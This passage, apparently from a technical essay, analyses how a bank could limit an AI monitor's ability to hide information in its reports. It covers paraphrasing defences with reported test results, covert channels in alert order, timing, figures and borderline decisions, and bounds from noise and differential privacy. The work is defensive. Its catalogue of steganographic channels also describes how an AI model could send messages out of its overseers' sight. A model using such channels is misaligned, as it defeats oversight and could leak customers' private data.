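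Auditors could look for the code in the text itself, but theory limits how well this can work. A theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, which Rinberg and colleagues restate, shows that if standard cryptographic tools exist, then for any efficient test for hidden messages there is a hiding method that the test catches hardly more often than it flags honest text. The hiding method may be slow, so the theorem doesn't show that every test would fail against a practical code, but no test of the text alone can guarantee that a report is clean.

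An auditor can still catch an approved model hiding information in its reports by measuring the steganographic gap, which is how much more a suspected receiver gains from a report than a trusted reader does. Anwar and colleagues argue that this measure can even detect codes that survive paraphrasing. But an auditor who tests the wrong receiver or task could miss the leak. The bank therefore also needs a limit that holds whatever code the model uses. It can get one by reducing the number of different outputs the model can send across the output boundary.

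### Rewriting the report

A rewriter is a separate program that rewords each report while keeping its meaning. If it turned every wording of the same facts into one standard text, the monitor's choice of words could not carry a hidden message, but real rewriters only approximate this.

In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested rewriting as part of a complete defence. They made three altered versions of each of 104 answers written by two language models. One hid a message in the choice of tokens, another hid one to four bits in synonyms, and the third hid eight bits in invisible characters. A detector then selected texts for a small language model to rewrite, and a simple program removed suspicious invisible characters. They also tried the same defences on every text, without a detector.

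| Out of 104 | No detector, always applied | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers changed | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter destroyed nearly every synonym message it received, but the cautious detector sent it only one of the 104, so a better rewriter wouldn't have helped with the other 103.

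In a smaller experiment with 48 answers, some senders switched to the other text-based method whenever a message failed. In the last of four rounds they delivered 19 or 20 bits in total, compared with 10 for senders who never switched. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Making the rewriter's wording partly random gave no clear advantage.

The bank should therefore rewrite every report rather than rely on a detector. It has only one report a week, so an investigator can check that the new version keeps the facts. The rewriter should come from a different developer, since two copies of one model might share a code. That developer should also commit to the rewriter, so that the proof covers the text the board reads.

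This would not stop every code. Dimgba and Williams counted a message as stopped if their decoder couldn't recover all of it, so part of a "stopped" message might have survived. They also cite research in which models trained under oversight and paraphrasing could still communicate secretly. A faithful rewriter has to keep the facts, so a monitor could encode a message in its choice of facts.

Fixed fields, suggested earlier as a limit on persuasion, remove the wording, but the monitor can still hide information in the numbers. If it estimates fraud losses to the nearest pound, there are ten million possible figures from £10,000,000 to £19,999,999, enough for each to stand for a different one of the bank's ten million accounts. Rounding to the nearest million would leave room for about three bits of hidden information.

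### Order and timing

A monitor can send about 525 bits through the order of 100 alerts, and sorting the alerts by case number reduces this to zero. A separate program has to assign the case numbers at random, or the monitor could hide a message in those instead. If an auditor draws the report's five example cases at random, the monitor can no longer send 19 bits by choosing them.

If the monitor can send its report at any minute of the day, its choice of minute can carry about ten bits. The bank can prevent this by having another machine release the report at nine o'clock every Monday. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding or cutting them to standard lengths.

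Alerts can't wait until Monday, because thieves move money quickly. The bank could release them every hour and fill each batch to a fixed size with encrypted dummy alerts. Someone watching the network would then see the same traffic every hour. A trustee who decrypted the batch could still count the real alerts, so this would not stop a leak to a trustee.

### Noise added outside the monitor

A separate program can also add noise to the monitor's decisions. Suppose that each week 24 accounts are so close to the alert threshold that either decision would look reasonable. The monitor could spell out a 24-bit account number by flagging some of them and not others. If the separate program reverses each decision with probability f, the 24 decisions can carry reliably, on average, at most

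24 × [1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)] bits.

This is about 13 bits at f = 0.1 and about 4.5 bits at f = 0.25. It reaches zero only at f = 0.5, when the monitor's judgment no longer affects the result. The bank would have to accept some wrong decisions to narrow the channel. It would also need an independent program to decide which accounts are borderline, or the monitor could avoid the noise by moving those accounts' scores away from the threshold.

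For published totals, differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. It limits how far one person's data can affect the output of A, which here is the whole process including the noise:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

This can hold even if the approved model was built to leak, but the bank has to limit how much one customer can change the total. It could run a fresh copy of the model on each account, accept only a 0 or a 1 from each copy, add up the answers and add noise to the total. At ε = 0.1, a receiver who thought there was a 50% chance that a customer had given to the protest group could become at most 52.5% sure after reading the noisy total.

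Repeated reports weaken this protection. Over 52 weeks, ε could add up to 5.2, and the receiver could become more than 99% sure. To keep the year's total at 0.1, the bank would have to add noise of about 520 customers to each weekly figure instead of about ten.

The guarantee also covers only secrets about individual customers. If every copy of the model contained the same cryptographic key, enough of them could answer 1 to move the total by a thousand, and noise equivalent to ten customers would not hide the change. They could leak the key this way over several reports.

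Differential privacy can't protect the person an alert is meant to name. Suppose that D contains a customer's fraudulent payments, that D′ contains innocent payments in their place, and that S is the set of outputs that include an alert about this customer. If the monitor catches the fraud 90% of the time, the inequality requires

Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] ≥ 0.9 · e^(−ε).

At ε = 0.1, the system would have to raise an alert about the innocent customer at least 81% of the time. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would require e^ε to be at least 900, so ε would have to be about 6.8 or more. A single alert could then multiply the odds that the customer had committed fraud by 900. A better way of adding noise can't solve this, because the limit follows from the detection and false-alarm rates alone.

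The bank can still prevent an alert about one customer from containing hidden information about another, such as the donor, if the copy of the model that examines each account sees no other customer's records. The donor's own account could trigger an alert, and the trustees would then have to decide whether to reveal the name.
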